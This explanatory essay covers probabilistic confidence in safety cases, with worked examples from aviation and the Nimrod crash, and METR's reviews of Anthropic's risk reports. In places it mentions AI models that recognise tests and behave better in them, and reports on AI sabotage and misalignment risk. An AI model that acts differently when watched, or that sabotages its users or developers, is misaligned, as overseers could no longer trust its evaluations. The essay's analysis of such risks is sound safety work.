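| Stage | Belief in the claim, given the evidence | Belief in the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
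| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| Stages follow without delay | | 80% |

Multiplying the seven numbers gives 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the floor is zero. The floor doesn't depend on the claims being independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. For either method to give 95%, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, which they consider very hard to justify for claims about how executives and attackers will behave. The seven claims are also only a small part of a full safety case.

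The calculation is more useful for comparing doubts. If the developer refuted the defeater about detection, and belief in that stage's evidence rose from 60% to 85%, the product would rise from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater about shutdown might raise belief in that stage's evidence from 80% to 90%, which would raise the product to only 20%. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that the work on detection would take less effort, so the developer should start there. That advice could still hold if the individual probabilities were quite far off.

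Both methods perversely give a more thorough argument a lower score, because every extra step adds some doubt. A developer could raise its score by leaving out a warrant, just as deleting rules raised the reliability score in Bhardwaj's agent framework.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that these methods can't yet produce a trustworthy absolute probability for a claim as broad as "no unacceptable cyber risk", and that for a complete case the result could easily fall to zero. They suggest putting the number inside the claim instead, for example by arguing that the probability of losses above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. They think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks. Practitioners seem at least as sceptical. Of 19 interviewed for a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of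 quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### Logic first, numbers afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby would have reviewers establish logical soundness before calculating any probabilities. Reviewers first check that the sub-claims and warrants together imply each claim, and that the evidence is good enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Then they search for defeaters. They assign probabilities only after the argument has survived both stages, as a further check on where it is weakest.

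In their December 2025 report, published after the work by Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods give very low numbers for almost any large argument, and both treat the conclusion as if it depended on every sub-claim being true. Some sub-claims are separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, so they should raise confidence. If testing would reveal 90% of possible faults and a separate analysis of the code would reveal 80%, together they would reveal at least 90%, and 98% if they miss faults independently. The new method uses a different formula for each kind of step in the argument.

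A better formula probably wouldn't rescue the shutdown argument, though. Detection, revision and shutdown all have to work, so multiplying seems appropriate there.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to decide where engineers can relax their standards. Aviation rules divide software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do, and developers do less checking at the lower levels. If dropping an expensive test reduces confidence in a claim from 99% to 97%, that may be acceptable for a minor cabin system but not for flight controls. Only the amount and rigour of the evidence may change between levels, and the logic must be sound at all of them.

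### Calculations that gave implausible answers

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a study of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They made slight changes to the inventors' own examples and recalculated. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce several of the results.

In one example, a system was safe if its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, making it almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

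In another example, two sub-claims, one at 95% and one at 50%, averaged 72.5%. Splitting the stronger sub-claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their procedure would reject, before any calculation, an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. Their formula also multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the answer would have been 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, because dividing a body of evidence should lower the confidence in each part. They are right about test results, because 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of 0.1%, but each set of 300 supports a bound of only 1%.

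These replies deal well with the extreme cases, but they are less convincing for a step that is doubtful without being absurd. Suppose 19 equally weighted sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 60%. Their average is 97%, which looks safe. A reviewer could reject the weak sub-claim beforehand, but Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their new formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. They recommend inspecting the numbers throughout the argument, not only the one at the top.

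Graydon and Holloway also objected that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them against experience. To answer this objection, someone would have to collect many safety cases with a calculated confidence of, say, 95% and find out how many of their conclusions were true, rather than just defend a particular formula.

### Nimrod and the aircraft that was "safe anyway"

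On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence over the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

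Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and a further 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and also described how cuts and reorganisation at the ministry had drawn attention away from airworthiness.

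Probabilities would not have helped much, because an engineer who already believes that an aircraft is safe will give each step of the safety case a high probability, and the result will reflect that belief.

Inability arguments for AI can be circular in the same way. Barrett and colleagues, in their checklist of defeaters, describe a test meant to show that a model can't do something, designed by people who already assumed that AI systems lack the ability. Such designers might see no reason to give the model good tools or many attempts. The model would then fail, and the developer would cite the failure as evidence of inability.

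Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. Their main criticism is that most published examples start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe by citing design decisions that reduced the danger as well as test results, and they keep revising the case until the engine goes out of service.

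### Verbal grades in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, though it expresses its confidence in most of the conclusions in words rather than numbers. The misalignment section of the August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight main claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely".

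The conclusion is stronger than any of the four sub-claims that support it, two of which use the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". It can be stronger because the sub-claims are separate reasons to doubt the same thing: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of them. If they were necessary steps in a chain, the stronger conclusion would be a mistake.

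How much the lines of evidence strengthen one another depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a flaw, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 1.5%. If a shared weakness made the four worth only one, the chance would be about 11%. One possible shared weakness is that models recognise tests and behave better in them, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment.

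Verbal grades also make changes hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Without a probability range for each grade, the risk could have doubled or increased a hundredfold. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

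### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, including one from February 2026 which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

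METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. So METR was highly confident in the conclusion but had little confidence in Anthropic's argument for it. A single percentage for "confidence in the safety case" would have hidden that difference.

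The conclusion also applied to fewer models than readers might have assumed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### How "less than 2" described an estimate of 1.97

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR also read. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

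Using the private report's numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but it understated what Anthropic's own evidence indicated. Anthropic privately put the chance that the factor was above 2 at less than half, but not negligible. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3.

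The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

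Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about the index and the choice of analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels the range "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, but it is a statement of belief with no stated 95% confidence level.

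### What METR could see and what the public could see

METR's access has varied greatly between reviews. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), covered a report on whether Claude models might sabotage their users or developers. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report for Opus 4.6 and found its evidence generally clear. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

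| Review published | Subject | What METR saw | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material | Redacted parts of the report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other material | Redacted parts of the report |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Some evidence the report relied on |
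| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal report only | The internal report; nothing redacted from the review |
| November 2026 | Acceleration of research | Private report, internal data, interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November assessment was by far the most intensive. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

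Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is sensible, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could itself increase the risk. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

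Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the process. A veto right still makes the published reviews, as a set, weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether a less favourable review would have been published. METR expects different terms in future.

### Grading the assurance an outside review provides

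"Independently reviewed" could describe every row of the table. Accountants avoid this ambiguity by naming the level of assurance they provide. For "reasonable assurance", they gather enough evidence to state that a set of accounts is fairly presented. For "limited assurance", they gather less evidence and state only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

The distinction between limited and reasonable assurance fits METR's work, although it was not an accounting engagement. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find gaps in the argument, as METR did in the February case, but usually can't discover that the company left out an unfavourable result. The October review therefore supports at most limited assurance. The November assessment comes closer to reasonable assurance on the narrow question of how much research has accelerated, although METR's uncertainty is too large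 for a firm opinion.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale specifically for AI in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The November assessment would probably fall in one of the lowest two. The assessors had deep access, but they worked for a fixed number of weeks and relied largely on records and interviews that Anthropic provided.

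A level describes what the auditor could verify, and the public may be able to verify much less. METR partly made up for this in November by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers tell which conclusions depend on METR's word alone.
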